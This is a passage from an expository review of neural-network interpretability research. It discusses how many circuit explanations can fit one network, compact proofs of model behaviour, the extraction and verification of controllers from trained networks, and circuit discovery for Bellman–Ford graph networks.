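Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied groups of neurons together across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs carry out the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. The two formulas give different scores, but a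 description that ignores the size of the scores can cover both.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Even when researchers agree on a level of description, the usual tests can accept many explanations of the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the parity of two bits. XOR can be written as different formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The paper lists 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR using only AND, OR and NOT.

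They tested two common strategies for explaining a network:

- **Circuit first.** Find a part of the network, called a circuit, that gives the right answers by itself, then work out which logic gate each of its neurons represents. The gates must be consistent with the neurons' activity on all the test inputs.
- **Algorithm first.** Choose a formula, then look for neurons that play the role of its intermediate values.

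The algorithm-first strategy uses interventions. Suppose the formula computes P = "A or B" and Q = "A and B", then outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. On the input (1, 0), P is 1, Q is 0 and the output is 1. The researcher replaces the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold P with their activity from a run on (0, 0), where P is 0. If the formula describes the network, the network's output should change to 0. A perfect score means the network responds to every such swap as the formula predicts.

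The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. For the other strategy, the researchers tried only two formulas on this network, and both achieved perfect scores, in 159 placements altogether. These counts treat the same formula in different neurons as separate explanations, so they don't mean that the network runs 45,543 algorithms. Still, two different formulas passed the strictest available test on the same network.

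Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

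### Do different circuits mean different computations?

Two circuits can use different connections and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their main task, the model had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The researchers drew the words from four bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. An automatic method then removed every connection whose removal barely changed the output. Three runs for each model and set of words gave 75 circuits.

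In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined connections. But repeated runs on the same band shared only 39%, so the low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections selected for just one band also improved accuracy on the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

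Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models where the rules relied on different components. The main experiment could still have missed very small effects, or differences at particular positions in the text.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the inputs and got a less reassuring result. Mahale analysed how GPT-2 small chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence, using 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the circuits, was that the early layers do most of the computation, and the next most common,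 from 28%, was that the late layers do.

A third of Mahale's circuits had ten connections out of 32,491, so some of the disagreement may come from circuits too small to do the task. Circuits of the same size also agreed more often than random ones did. Still, finding a circuit with one set of reasonable settings is weak evidence that it's the only one, or even that it behaves like circuits found with other settings.

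A single answer can't always be traced to one group of neurons, either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and final answer is Scar. On 28 questions, overwriting a chosen group of 12 neurons made the models prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that, on 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to cause the switch.

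### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique. It may be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

The analogy works only if the explanations agree on every case that matters. For the parity transformers described earlier, "flip one bit at every 1" and "count the 1s, then look up the answer" fit typical strings equally well but predict different outputs for strings with an unusual number of 1s. For addition modulo 59, the choice of explanation matters much less because someone can check all 3,481 answers.

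An explanation can also fit the results of one kind of intervention but not another. When Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero in a model answering questions about capital cities, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This result fits the explanation that the 12 neurons hold information about the particular city, but the result of a second test does not. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model depended on their signal but apparently did not use it to tell one city from another.

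Mahale's objection is about auditing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and that documentation is of little use if a second competent analyst would contradict it.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that this rule did not leave only one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

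A more demanding test is whether the explanation helps to prove something about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a guaranteed bound on a model's performance. Trying every input would also give a guarantee, but an accurate explanation allows a much shorter proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that learn a generalisation of modular addition, and its explanation gave useful bounds for a large fraction of them. Many of the others turned out not to fit the explanation.

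### Turning weights into a controller and proving it correct

When inputs can be any length, testing can't establish even which function a network computes. The Neural GPU, for example, had hidden failures on long carries. Papazov and colleagues prove that, for controllers that read and write on an unlimited grid, no algorithm can take any two controllers and return a length L such that, if they agree on every input up to length L, they agree on all inputs.

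The proof is close to the earlier halting-problem argument about how long the examples that identify a Turing machine must be.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular controller correct, but a network's own states are far too numerous to inspect. Papazov and colleagues therefore extract a small controller from the trained network:

1. Run the network on sample inputs and record its memory vector at every step.
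2. Link any two vectors closer together than some distance ε, and treat each linked cluster as one state.
3. If the same state and symbol lead to several clusters, merge those clusters.
4. If a state now requires two different actions for the same symbol, halve ε and start again.

This procedure does not use the expert's internal states. For binary addition, 100 runs produced a controller with 22 states, twice as many as the expert's 11. Decimal multiplication needed 2,000 runs and produced 182 states.

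The researchers used a more direct method for the networks whose weights are probabilities. They continued training with a growing penalty of 1 − Σp² on each set of probabilities p. The penalty is zero only when one probability in the set is 1. They then kept only the most probable transition and action in each case, which gave a 17-state controller for binary addition.

To prove that an extracted controller matches the expert, the researchers divided the computation into phases, such as "scanning the left number" or "returning with a carry". For each phase, they listed the expert's state, the extracted states that may correspond to it, and the symbols that can occur. For every listed symbol, both controllers must write the same thing, make the same move, and arrive at a matching phase. The researchers also showed that no valid input leads outside the listed phases. By induction, the controllers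 agree at every step on valid inputs of any length.

The proof for the 22-state binary addition controller took 27 phases and 50 such checks, and the proof for decimal multiplication took 207 phases and 1,509 checks. The eight proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and the controller that runs any Turing machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote them, the researchers verified the arguments, and a program checks the individual transitions.

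These proofs show that the 22-state controller gives the same answers as the 11-state expert, reads and writes the same symbols, and makes the same moves. It therefore follows the same visible procedure, although it keeps track of its place differently. The proofs cover the same kind of visible behaviour that was recorded for training.

The proofs apply to the extracted controllers. Extending them to the networks requires a further assumption, which the researchers tested but did not prove. With the clustering method, they assume that no additional run would change the extracted graph. For binary addition, the graph stopped changing after the fourth of 100 runs, which is good evidence. For decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence is much weaker.

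The probability method relies on the assumption that the memory always stays close enough to a single definite state for the right action to keep the highest score. After the extra training, the largest probability in each set was within about 10⁻⁷ of 1 for the arithmetic networks. If these small errors simply added up, they could total about 1 after some ten million steps, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of 1s takes 50 million steps.

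Cai, Shin and Song avoided this difficulty in their recursive networks by resetting the hidden state at every call, so a finite set of tests could verify the network itself. The networks of Papazov and colleagues keep one memory throughout, so they need less help from the training data but are harder to verify.

### Ten weights that run Bellman–Ford

Circuit searches are easier to judge when theory predicts what they should find. *MINAR* provides such a case for graph networks, using Nerem and colleagues' setup for two steps of Bellman–Ford. With the setup's penalty on weights, the theory predicts a network with ten non-zero weights. The trained network had 18,240 connections between neurons.

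To find the important connections, the researchers ran each graph through the network twice, once normally and once with every edge length set to zero and the starting distances swapped. For each connection, they estimated how much the output would change if that connection carried its value from the altered run. They then built a circuit from complete paths between input and output, starting with the connections that had the largest estimated effects.

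The search recovered the predicted circuit of ten weights. By itself, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. When the researchers removed only these ten weights, the loss rose to about 21,871. The circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary for the network's performance on these tests.

The full network performed well on larger graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but the ten weights of the final circuit did so by themselves only after about 3,000. A larger circuit already worked at epoch 1,000, and the penalty then gradually removed its surplus connections. In another setup, the smallest circuit did not appear until around epoch 18,000. A network can therefore perform well on larger graphs before training has finished simplifying it, and someone who examined this one at epoch 1,000 would have described a more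 complicated mechanism.

The tool also exposed a shortcut in a network trained simultaneously to compute shortest distances and to decide which nodes the source can reach within two steps, as breadth-first search does. The network got every reachability answer right on a large test set that included graphs much bigger than those in training. But the circuit showed that it derived reachability from its internal value for the distance instead of working it out separately. It multiplied that value by −0.29 and added 2.65, so a node counted as reachable if its distance was small enough.

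This works when unreachable nodes keep their starting distance of 1,000 and real distances are short. It should fail on a reachable node at the end of a very long edge, since breadth-first search ignores edge lengths. The test set had too few such cases, if any, to reveal the problem.

The method is less conclusive when nobody knows beforehand which algorithm the network learned. The researchers trained one network on seven graph algorithms, and at test time it got 98% on breadth-first search but only 36% on depth-first search. The circuits they found used under 1% of the connections, and the circuits for Bellman–Ford and two other algorithms that depend on edge lengths overlapped heavily. The overlap shows which parts of the network the tasks share, but it does not give the steps of any of the seven algorithms.
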